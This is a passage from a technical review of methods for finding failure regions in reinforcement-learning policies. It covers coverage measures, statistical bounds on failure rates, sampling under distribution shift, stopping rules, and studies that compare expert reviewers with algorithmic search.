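Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey the available measures, including a set that Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed for reinforcement learning in 2024. Each dimension of the state gets a range, from the lowest to the highest value that occurred in training. Suppose there are D dimensions and the tester divides each range into k equal sections. The survey defines the measures in words, which translate into formulas roughly like this:

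- State boundary coverage = (lower ends reached + upper ends reached) / 2D
- k-multisection state coverage = sections visited / kD
- State-action coverage = distinct state-action pairs visited / all possible pairs
- Coverage of t-way combinations = combinations of sections visited / (C(D, t) × k^t)

Cart Pole has a four-dimensional state space and two actions. If the tests reach both ends of the cart's position range and one end of the pole's angle range, they cover three of the eight boundaries, so boundary coverage is 38 per cent. With ten sections per dimension, the same tests might visit 34 of the 40 sections, for a k-multisection coverage of 85 per cent. The full grid has 10⁴ cells and therefore 20,000 state-action pairs. If the tests visit 5,000 of them, state-action coverage is 25 per cent.

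Ranges taken from training are too narrow for a spurious feature that never varied there. If the sky was blue in every training episode, the range for sky colour is a single value, and a test suite can reach full coverage without testing a grey sky. The tester has to widen such ranges by hand.

The last formula comes from combinatorial testing, which checks how the parts of a system interact. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a data set. This measure suits spurious features. Suppose the car ahead always stops at red and drives at green. Ordinary runs contain both colours and both kinds of movement, so single-value coverage is 100 per cent. But they contain only two of the four colour-movement pairs, and one of the missing pairs is the failure region of the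 copying policy.

Coverage drops quickly as the combinations include more dimensions. The table is based on 10,000 starting states drawn uniformly at random from the whole space, which has ten dimensions with ten sections each.

| Dimensions combined | Possible combinations | Expected share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 4,500 | 100% |
| 3 | 120,000 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 63% |
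| 5 | 25.2 million | 10% |
| 10 | 10 billion | at most 0.0001% |

The same tests cover all 100 sections of the individual variables but visit at most one in a million of the joint cells. Counting every state along runs of 200 steps raises the share of joint cells visited to at most one in 5,000.

Near-complete coverage is realistic only with very few dimensions. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) mapped the failures of a Lunar Lander policy with 4 million evenly spaced tests, varying only two parameters, the components of the starting force. That gives 2,000 values per parameter, but with ten parameters the same number of tests would give fewer than five values each. In larger tasks, testers can cover only combinations of two or three dimensions, unless they have a model of the environment that makes complete classification possible.

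### Projecting the states onto a map

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the huge joint grid by projecting the states onto two dimensions. The projection uses t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar states close together. Kusari then lays a grid over the resulting map and calculates the approximate pseudo-coverage:

APC = occupied grid cells / all grid cells

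After each batch of training episodes, the algorithm updates the measure by making a new map from the latest states and adding the map's occupied cells to the earlier count. But t-SNE arranges each map separately, so the same cell can represent different situations in different batches. The edges of the grid also depend on the visited states, so a type of situation that never occurred may not leave a gap on the map. Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage" because a higher value is better but does not correspond to a share of the real state space.

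*Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to the internal memory of a speech recognition network. A tester can fit this projection once and place all later states on the same grid. The paper's basic state coverage is the share of grid cells visited in training that the tests also visit. A boundary version counts cells up to a set number of steps outside that area. Both measures could be useful for policies with memory, which can respond differently to the same observation.

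But this projection can easily hide the difference between states that break a correlation seen in training. If the light and the car ahead always change together in training, the method merges them into one direction and discards the direction in which they differ. A red light with a moving car and a green light with a stopped car can then project to the same point, even though the copying policy fails by driving in the first case and by waiting too long in the second.

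### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Several studies report that coverage-guided searches find more failures. *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports finding about 60 per cent more failing cases than random search did, and the cases were 4.6 to 14.1 per cent more diverse. Du and colleagues found that tests generated to increase coverage helped expose defects in speech recognition.

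*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CureFuzz found more failures, and more distinct types of failure, than an earlier method. CureFuzz measures novelty with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on every state the search visits. The prediction error is high in unfamiliar states, so the search prioritizes configurations that lead to them. The error isn't measured relative to the size of the state space, so it can guide a search but can't show how much of the space is left.

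In these comparisons, the competing methods differ in more than their use of coverage. A fuzzer that beats random search may owe its success to the way it alters configurations that earned little reward. Mazouni and Gotlieb separated the two by running MDPFuzz with and without its coverage guidance. MDPFuzz calculates how likely a run's sequence of states is, given earlier runs:

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

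where p is an estimated probability density, and keeps configurations whose runs score low.

Mazouni and Gotlieb found at least as many failures without coverage guidance as with it on all seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. The version without guidance found 33 per cent more failures in the driving simulator CARLA and 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Both versions beat random testing on six tasks, so the fuzzing itself was useful. Calculating coverage more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA. Trying other settings did not change the overall result, though the original code had favoured coverage guidance in CARLA.

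This is the strongest evidence against using coverage to guide a search, but it covers only one measure and is mostly based on the number of failures found. The variety of failures matters more than their number for describing failure regions. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's plots for CARLA and one other task, random testing found widely scattered failures, while both fuzzers found mostly clustered ones.

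Betten and colleagues compared how many distinct states two test suites visited. In Space Invaders, the suite chosen by their selection method visited 30.7 distinct states per test, against 2.3 for the alternative suite. In three of the four games, the suite with wider coverage also spread its failures over more policies. The exception was Breakout, where the two suites covered about the same number of states. Four games are too few to establish a general link between coverage and the spread of failures across policies.

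Full coverage of a grid can still leave failures undiscovered, because one test is enough to mark a cell as covered. If the policy fails from 5 per cent of the states in a cell, a single random test misses the problem 95 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Jiang and colleagues visited every cell of their grid and found that this did not reveal all the behaviour within the cells.

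**Neuron coverage** is the share of a network's neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold in at least one test. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in 2020. According to He and colleagues, that study found no relation between neuron coverage and reward. This is only indirect evidence about how coverage relates to failures, because reward is not the same as the number of failures. Guo and colleagues list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem for neural networks in general.

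Neuron coverage is also a poor way to look for spurious features. If the copying policy's network ignores the light, exactly the same neurons activate for red and green when the car ahead is moving. The red-light test that exposes the failure then adds no coverage after the green-light test, and a search that keeps only tests with new coverage would discard it.

Coverage of combinations is therefore most useful for identifying pairs of feature values that never occurred together. A tester can then test those pairs, whether or not the overall coverage percentage predicts failures.

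### A bound from random runs

A random sample can limit how often the policy fails without dividing up the state space at all. Suppose a tester draws n independent configurations from a fixed distribution and the policy passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

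p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. One failure raises it to 0.16 per cent and two raise it to 0.21 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds per run, that would take almost three years on one machine.

Smaller samples often miss rare failure regions. If a random run has a 0.001 probability of entering a region, 1,000 runs will all miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent, even if the policy fails there every time. With 3,000 runs, the probability falls to about 5 per cent.

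When the sample does contain failures, the tester may also want to know how many kinds are still missing. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that turned up exactly once:

probability that the next run shows a new kind of failure ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of these kinds. With 12 of them in 2,000 tests, the estimate is 0.6 per cent. The reasoning is that each of the 12 runs would have been a surprise if the tester had seen the other 1,999 first. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

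The answer depends on what counts as a kind. If the tester treats every failure as its own kind, f₁ is the number of failures. If all failures count as one kind, f₁ is zero once there are two. The tester should therefore fix the grouping beforehand, for example by the state in which the policy went wrong or by how the run unfolded, as *DreamTest* does.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds from those already seen:

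total ≈ kinds seen + f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the tester has seen 20 kinds in all, the estimate is 20 + 144/10, or about 34. So 14 kinds may be missing, although together they would appear in only about 0.6 per cent of runs. The formula tends to give too low a total when there are many very rare kinds.

*StateCraft* (2026) applies Chao1 to the 5,615 distinct states that a program reached by clicking through computer file systems. The program saw 890 of these states once and 530 twice, which gives an estimated total of 6,362 states and coverage of about 88 per cent. But the program opened only 9.6 per cent of the folders on average, with 63 per cent coverage at the top level and about 1 per cent at the seventh. The figures differ because Chao1 estimates how many states the same kind of exploration would eventually find, whereas the folder count includes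 folders that this exploration hardly ever reaches. *StateCraft* therefore warns that its estimate does not establish coverage of all reachable states.

### Why guided search needs a separate sample

These formulas require independent tests from a known distribution, but a guided search uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose a search spends 2,900 of its 3,000 tests on the tenth of the configuration space where rewards are lowest, leaving 100 for the rest. Those 100 tests would miss a failure region that makes up 1 per cent of the rest 37 per cent of the time. A random sample of 3,000 would put about 2,700 tests in the rest and would almost certainly find the region. The usual bound of 0.1 per cent could therefore be far too low for the guided search.

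Good-Turing fails in a different way. A fuzzer that finds a failure usually tries similar configurations next and finds the same kind again. If this happens with every kind, f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, drops to zero. The estimated probability of finding a new kind is then also zero, even though the repeats came from searching near known failures.

The simplest solution is to run a separate random sample after the search. The tester freezes the policy, fixes the sample size in advance and calculates the bound from these runs alone. A retrained policy needs a new sample, because the old sample contains the cases the developer has already repaired.

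The alternative is importance sampling, which weights each run by its probability in normal operation, p, divided by its probability under the search, q. This works only if the tester can calculate q and if q is above zero wherever the policy might fail. With a genetic algorithm, q is often impractical to calculate. A compromise is to draw a fixed share of the tests, say 20 per cent, at random from normal operation and use the search to generate the rest. No weight can then exceed 5, because q is always at least 0.2p. The tester still needs to know how likely the search is to propose each configuration. If that is impossible, the random 20 per cent can serve as a separate sample.

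Large weights make an estimate fragile. A common check is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

If 999 runs have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500, the effective sample size (ESS) is about 4, so the 1,000 runs are about as informative as four equally weighted runs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent that moves at random on a grid produces 5,000 episodes. For evaluating a different, trained policy, the ESS of these episodes was only about 100 at the worst step. Adding 200 episodes from a slightly randomized version of the trained policy raised it to 312, because these episodes covered situations the trained policy would meet.

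### When deployment changes the distribution

A bound applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. A sample from the training distribution contains few of the states where the correlation no longer holds, which are the states the tester is interested in.

Suppose the car ahead runs a red light in one of every 1,000 training episodes. A sample of 3,000 episodes then contains about three such cases. If the policy passes every episode, its overall failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But for the cases in which the car ahead runs the light, three passes only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 63 per cent.

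Now suppose the developer deploys the policy in a city where a car runs a red light in 5 per cent of episodes, 50 times as often as in the simulator. If no other situation becomes more than 50 times as likely, the failure rate there is at most 50 × 0.1 per cent, or 5 per cent. More generally, the tester can multiply the bound by the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common. If the simulator never lets a car run a red light, that factor is infinite and the sample gives no bound.

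The remedy is to sample the rare condition separately. With 3,000 runs in which the car ahead runs the light and 3,000 in which it doesn't, and no failures in either set, each condition has its own bound of 0.1 per cent. The tester can then combine them for any city by weighting each bound by how often its condition occurs there. (Because both bounds have to hold, the confidence in the combined figure is at least 90 per cent, not 95.)

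A tester can find conditions that need this treatment by comparing the tests with recordings from the place where the policy will be used. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure for comparing two data sets, called set-difference combinatorial coverage. Here, it is the percentage of distinct combinations in the recordings that do not occur in the tests. If recorded traffic contains 4,000 pairs of feature values and the tests lack 200 of them, the result is 5 per cent. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, and the tester should start with the pairs that occur most often or would lead to the most harm. The recordings can come from human drivers, so the policy need not be in use yet.

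### When to stop

No coverage figure marks the point at which testing is complete, so the tester has to set targets before the search begins. A reasonable rule is to stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. Every valid pair of feature values has occurred in at least 59 random runs, or is on a list of omissions. If none of the 59 runs fails, the bound for that pair is about 5 per cent.
2. Every input has gone through a controlled test, or the tester has given a reason for leaving it out.
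3. The tests have included all single interventions and all pairs of suspected features, at a stated set of states.
4. A fresh random sample from the expected conditions of use gives an upper bound on the failure rate below the target, with separate samples for rare conditions that matter.
5. The Good-Turing estimate from that sample is also below its target.

The numbers are choices that depend on how harmful a failure would be. A report on the traffic task might look like this, with invented figures:

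| | Denominator | Examined | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 180 valid pairs of feature values | 176 pairs, at least 59 runs each | 4 pairs with a lorry ahead |
| Features | 8 inputs | 8 inputs | Glare, which the simulator cannot produce |
| Interventions | 28 pairs of features | 10 pairs, at 40 states | 18 pairs and all larger combinations |
| Failure rate, normal traffic | Expected mix of traffic in the city | 3,000 random runs, no failures, bound 0.1% | Other cities |
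| Failure rate, car ahead runs the light | All such crossings in the simulator | 3,000 random runs, no failures, bound 0.1% | Crossings with more than one lane |

If one run in a final sample fails, the tester should not add runs until the bound is acceptable. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,750 runs from the start to reach a bound of 0.1 per cent. If the plan did not allow for a failure, the tester should report the higher bound, or trace the failure, have the policy repaired and begin again with a new sample.

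## Expert review compared with algorithmic search

The search for failure regions still depends on people to decide which states are realistic, suggest features to test and describe the region in words. A developer could instead have experts do the whole search by watching the agent. Most studies of people looking for faults are small, and the faults people looked for were usually easier to notice than reliance on a spurious feature.

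### What a reviewer adds

People who know a task often notice an impossible state without having written a rule to detect it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and plans by predicting future states. The agent sometimes predicted that a base would regain health, which cannot happen in that game. The researchers wrote scripts to find similar violations of the rules and checked the results by hand. Such scripts can check any number of predictions, but writing them requires someone who knows the game's rules.

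Reviewers can also identify concepts that aren't among the policy's inputs. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten people who work with reinforcement learning. One described a self-driving car that kept crashing in roundabouts. According to the team's explanation tool, the policy treated the roundabout as an intersection with missing traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. ReCCoVER could only have named one of the policy's existing inputs, which probably didn't include "roundabout".

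The controlled test is still necessary after a reviewer has suggested a cause, because the cause may be wrong. An explanation from another interviewee's tool attributed a car's acceleration to the next light being about to turn green, but the interviewee suspected that the road simply went downhill. A third interviewee found it hard to distinguish bad decisions from good ones that were too sophisticated to follow.

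People can also judge whether a failure matters. If the reward function penalizes all collisions equally, the measure H can be the same for hitting a traffic cone and hitting a cyclist. A developer could set different penalties, but only for kinds of harm that someone anticipated.

### How well people find faults in agents

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) asked 13 graduate students to diagnose a faulty driving agent. It drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen, and then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, a tool that retrieves clips of recorded driving that match conditions chosen from menus, such as "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4". The other five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. Each session took about 45 minutes.

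Four of the eight students with queries identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five with summaries. If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of queries would occur about 32 per cent of the time, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that queries work better.

The students' revisions are more informative. Queries seem to have helped them test guesses more than come up with them. After two example clips, four of the five students in the summary group had the correct trigger among their guesses, but three of them later dropped it for a less exact answer. They complained that they couldn't call up the clips they needed to check their ideas. In the query group, only two of the eight had guessed the trigger at that stage. Six revised their guesses after running queries, and four of those improved their scores.

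This fault was fairly obvious because the researchers had told the students that the agent was trying to cause collisions and that something triggered it, and the menus listed the trigger's exact conditions. The tool also searches only recorded runs, so a developer couldn't use it to examine a red light with the car ahead moving if that combination had never occurred.

Wu and colleagues tested seven developers with LangXRL, a tool that explains an agent's decisions in sentences such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian". The tool hides one object at a time and measures how much the policy's action probabilities change. The researchers replaced the agent's action at ten time steps in each of two tasks, then asked the developers to report abnormal decisions.

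In the driving task, the developers using LangXRL found 61 of the 70 replaced actions (ten for each of seven people), or 87.1 per cent. They found 66.2 per cent with an older explanation tool, but this figure can't come from the same simple count, since 66.2 per cent of 70 is 46.3, which isn't a whole number. They also reported 33 other decisions while using LangXRL. Other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal and rejected six. Wu and colleagues give the rate of wrong reports as 18.2 per cent, which is six out of 33. The six rejected reports are 6.4 per cent of all 94 reports.

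The detection rate would probably be lower for learned faults. Replacing an action interrupts what the agent was doing, whereas a copying policy drives through a red light as smoothly as through a green one. The comparison between the tools is also uneven, because the older tool gave its explanations in plain text, without LangXRL's interactive display. Each developer used both tools, so practice could explain part of the gain if they used the older one first.

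Khanna and colleagues ran a larger and harder test with 65 people who had played strategy games but had no training in AI. Participants watched a replay of the StarCraft agent losing a game. The replay paused at two decisions, and participants spent 10 to 40 minutes on each, looking for errors in a diagram of the agent's predictions. Each diagram contained five known bugs, all of which came from the agent's natural errors, though the researchers exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily.

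About half the participants followed a review procedure called AAR/AI, which the researchers adapted from military debriefings. For each decision, participants wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They then went through the diagram row by row. The other participants could search however they liked.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
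| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the known bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known bug | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of bugs found, but the average participant still missed more than three-quarters of them. The last row may overstate false alarms, because some reports could describe real problems that weren't among the ten bugs.

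Several reviewers together would find more. If each finds any given bug with probability 0.23, independently of the others, ten reviewers find 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or 93 per cent, of the bugs. If the probability is 0.08, they find 57 per cent. The true figures would be lower because reviewers tend to miss the same, harder bugs. Ten reviewers who follow the procedure would also produce about 108 reports that match no known bug, and someone would have to check them.

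### Putting a group of failures into words

A reviewer may also get failures that an algorithm has already grouped. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with an image classifier that detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Two algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, grouped similar-looking images on which the classifier often failed. A baseline picked at random from the images the classifier got wrong. The researchers did not plant any of the errors.

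Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where the classifier did badly, such as on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on the new images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

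| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random failures | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between DOMINO and the random failures was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched nearly all the images in a group were no more likely to be correct than those that matched few. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms.

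Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a driving policy fails in 20 of 1,000 similar episodes with a lorry ahead. A reviewer who sees only the failures will reasonably conclude that the policy cannot cope with lorries, even though it fails only 2 per cent of the time. Showing passing episodes alongside the failures would help, and some of the students asked for more images for this purpose.

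The students also disagreed with each other. Three people described each group, and for the groups from the two algorithms, all three gave the same description 25 per cent of the time. In 30 per cent of cases, all three descriptions differed. Mai, Khanna and Dodge warn that assessments of a single agent can vary widely just because people approach the task differently. In AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), Alan Fern, who worked on the StarCraft study, says that success rates varied a lot when reviewers explored freely. With the review procedure, they found more bugs, and more consistently.

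### Failures that reviewers never get to see

All of these studies gave participants material that contained the faults. In an ordinary review, the failure may not happen while anyone is watching. If the car ahead runs a red light once in 1,000 episodes, a reviewer who watches 100 episodes has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it, however skilled they are.

A reviewer can avoid this problem by asking for interventions, but only after suspecting the right feature, whereas an algorithm can go through every input without a prior hypothesis.

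### The time it takes

ReCCoVER produced about 141 alternative environments for its taxi task. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 4.7 hours. That estimate is optimistic, since the students in the study by Johnson and colleagues needed 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group of images, including the instructions. At 10 minutes each, the shortest time Khanna and colleagues allowed for a decision, the review would take 23.5 hours.

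With 10,000 critical states and the same 8.81 environments per state, the reviewer would have to check 88,100 environments. At two minutes each, this would take 2,937 hours, or about 73 working weeks. Testing them with the same five policies and three steps per run takes 1.3 million simulated steps, or 22 minutes at 1,000 steps per second. If each run takes 30 seconds instead, the total is about 3,670 machine hours, which 100 machines could finish in a day and a half. These figures exclude the time to train the comparison policies.

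Reviewers can also share the work, but each new reviewer needs training. Khanna and colleagues spent 30 to 40 minutes teaching participants to use their display.

It makes more sense for people to review what the algorithm has found. In the taxi task, ReCCoVER flagged a quarter of the critical states. At that rate, it would flag 2,500 of 10,000 critical states, and reviewing one environment for each would take 83 hours. If the tester sorted these detections into 50 groups and the reviewer looked at five failing and five passing cases from each, the review would take about 17 hours.

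A reviewer can also check a random sample of the environments that the algorithm didn't flag. Suppose the reviewer examines n of them, finds no failure and would recognize a real failure with probability r. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of failures is then about

3/(nr)

The tester can estimate r by secretly mixing known failures into the sample. If the reviewer recognizes 12 of 20 of them, r is about 0.6, and 300 ordinary cases without a reported failure give a bound of 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An estimate from only 20 known failures is rough, and it will be too high if the known failures are easier to recognize than the unknown ones.

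### Experts who steer the search

Experts can also label states before the search begins, and the search can then use a classifier trained on those labels. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) added such a classifier to adaptive stress testing in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*.

The standard version needs a probability for every disturbance. In this highway simulation, the second agent, which controls the traffic, chose one of five actions for each of the eight nearest cars, which gives 390,625 combinations per step. The cars also react to each other, so it is hard to say how likely each combination is. Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the probabilities with a score for how dangerous the state looks:

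1. Record episodes from random simulation and from a simpler failure search.
2. Have people label each state as dangerous or safe.
3. Train a Bayesian neural network on equal numbers of both. Its prediction varies from one pass to the next, which gives an average danger score μ and a variance σ² for each state.
4. Run the search, and at each step before the end reward the second agent with (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h(s).

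Here h(s) is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and β weights the classifier. An episode that ends without a failure gets a reward of minus infinity.

The formula is meant to make the search rely on h(s) when the classifier is uncertain, but the classifier's term always keeps at least three-quarters of its weight because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. Multiplying σ² by 4 would let the weights cover the full range.

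To compare the failures found by each search, Du and Driggs-Campbell calculated the share of time steps in each episode that broke a set of formal rules for safe driving. In one starting configuration, the median share rose from 21 per cent with h(s) alone to 32 per cent with the classifier. It also rose in a second configuration.

They also tried replacing the human labels with the gap between the best and the average action value, but this helped only slightly. When a car has others on both sides and a safe distance ahead, it has one good action and several terrible ones, so the gap is large even though nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions are about equally bad, so the gap almost disappears. The human labels do not have this problem because they describe the whole scene.

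Every episode in the comparison ended in failure, so the result describes how dangerously the policy drove before each one. It doesn't show that the search found more failures or more kinds of failure. Du and Driggs-Campbell also don't say how many people labelled the states, so it is unclear whether other experts would have produced a similar classifier.

In the NASA poster *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino object that common ways of speeding up a failure search introduce "expert" bias and jeopardize independent testing. They offer no data for this one-line objection, but it applies directly to spurious features. People who label highway states will probably mark small gaps and sudden lane changes as dangerous, but a car that follows another through a red light at an empty crossing may look safe to them.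 A classifier trained on their labels would then steer the search away from the failure region.

The bias is worst if the people who built the agent also label the states, since they will probably overlook the same features both times. ReCCoVER's hand-picked feature subsets carry a similar risk. But Lin and colleagues found failures with far fewer tests when they combined a rough human judgement about difficulty with an even spread of tests. Expert guidance is therefore worth using to find failures quickly, as long as the tester also runs some tests chosen without that guidance. Removing the experts wouldn't remove all human bias, because someone still chooses the reward, the oracle and the range of each parameter.

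### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read far more episodes than a person. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for reviewing episodes with GPT-4. A person and an AI agent first spend up to 15 minutes building a house together in Minecraft. The person can then replay the episode and ask GPT-4 why the agent acted as it did.

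The language model reads a text log of events such as movements and changes in the agent's activity. One of the agents follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch led to each action, so it contains the reason for each decision. A neural policy leaves no such record, so a language model would have to infer the reason from behaviour, as a human reviewer does. It would also miss a red-light violation if the log left out the light's colour.

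Gu and colleagues also summarize earlier attempts to have language models explain robot behaviour. In one study, people preferred the model's explanations to rule-based ones. In two others, which used the robots' logs, the explanations were sometimes inaccurate, though one of these studies found them clear. This is a risk in a review because a clear explanation is easy to accept without testing it. These studies do not measure how many faults a language model finds. A developer who wants to use one as a reviewer can measure this by mixing known failures into the episodes, as with a human reviewer.

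### People and algorithms side by side

The table compares expert review with algorithmic search. Entries marked "measured" have evidence from a study, though often on an easier or different task. Those marked "reasoned" follow from how the methods work.

| | Expert review | Algorithmic search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group of images; 10 to 40 minutes per agent decision (measured: Johnson and colleagues; Khanna and colleagues) | From seconds to weeks for a first set of failures, depending on the simulator (partly measured: Lin and colleagues) |
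| Missed regions | One person finds 8 to 23% of subtle bugs and 87% of replaced actions (measured: Khanna and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) | Misses whatever the simulator or the search settings exclude (reasoned); the share of regions missed is unknown |
| False alarms | About half of the descriptions of error groups are wrong (measured: Johnson and colleagues) | Few false failures if the tester reruns each one, but the stated cause can be wrong (reasoned) |
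| Naming of causes | 4 of 8 people with queries and 1 of 5 with summaries found the exact trigger (measured: Amitai and colleagues) | Can test many features, but people have to supply their names (reasoned) |
| Repeatability | Three people agree on 25% of groups (measured: Johnson and colleagues) | Repeats exactly with the same random seed in a repeatable simulator; regions may differ between seeds (reasoned) |

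A false alarm can also waste more work in expert review than in algorithmic search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* notes that the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure may not produce a real failure, but one or a few simulator runs are enough to find out. A reviewer's wrong description can lead a team to collect data or retrain the policy for a problem that doesn't exist.

None of these studies gave people and an algorithm the same policy and budget. They also gave participants little chance to conclude that nothing was wrong. Amitai and colleagues told students there was a trigger, Khanna and colleagues asked people to find problems in a losing agent, and Johnson and colleagues required a description for every group. The results therefore do not show how often reviewers would report a failure region in a sound policy.

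A fair experiment would use tasks small enough for an algorithm like Pranger and colleagues' to classify every state, so the researchers would know all the failure regions. Some policies would rely on planted spurious features of different strengths, some would have faults that arose in normal training, and some would have no avoidable failures. One group of reviewers would work alone, a search algorithm would run without reviewers, and a second group would review the algorithm's output.

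The budget could be a sum of money. If a reviewer costs 60 dollars an hour and a machine costs 50 cents an hour, 480 dollars pays for eight hours of review or 960 machine hours. The combined group could have four hours of review and 480 machine hours. Reviewers would need a tool for forcing features to chosen values, and the machine time it uses would come out of their budget. Without this tool, they would never see the correlation break, and the experiment would compare access to the simulator instead of judgement.

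The researchers would count a region as found if it shares at least half its states with a true failure region, and record separately whether the answer names the right feature. They would need about 90 reviews per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent. If each reviewer examines six policies, each group needs about 30 people, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results. Fifteen would be enough if those results were independent, but a good reviewer tends to do well on all six.
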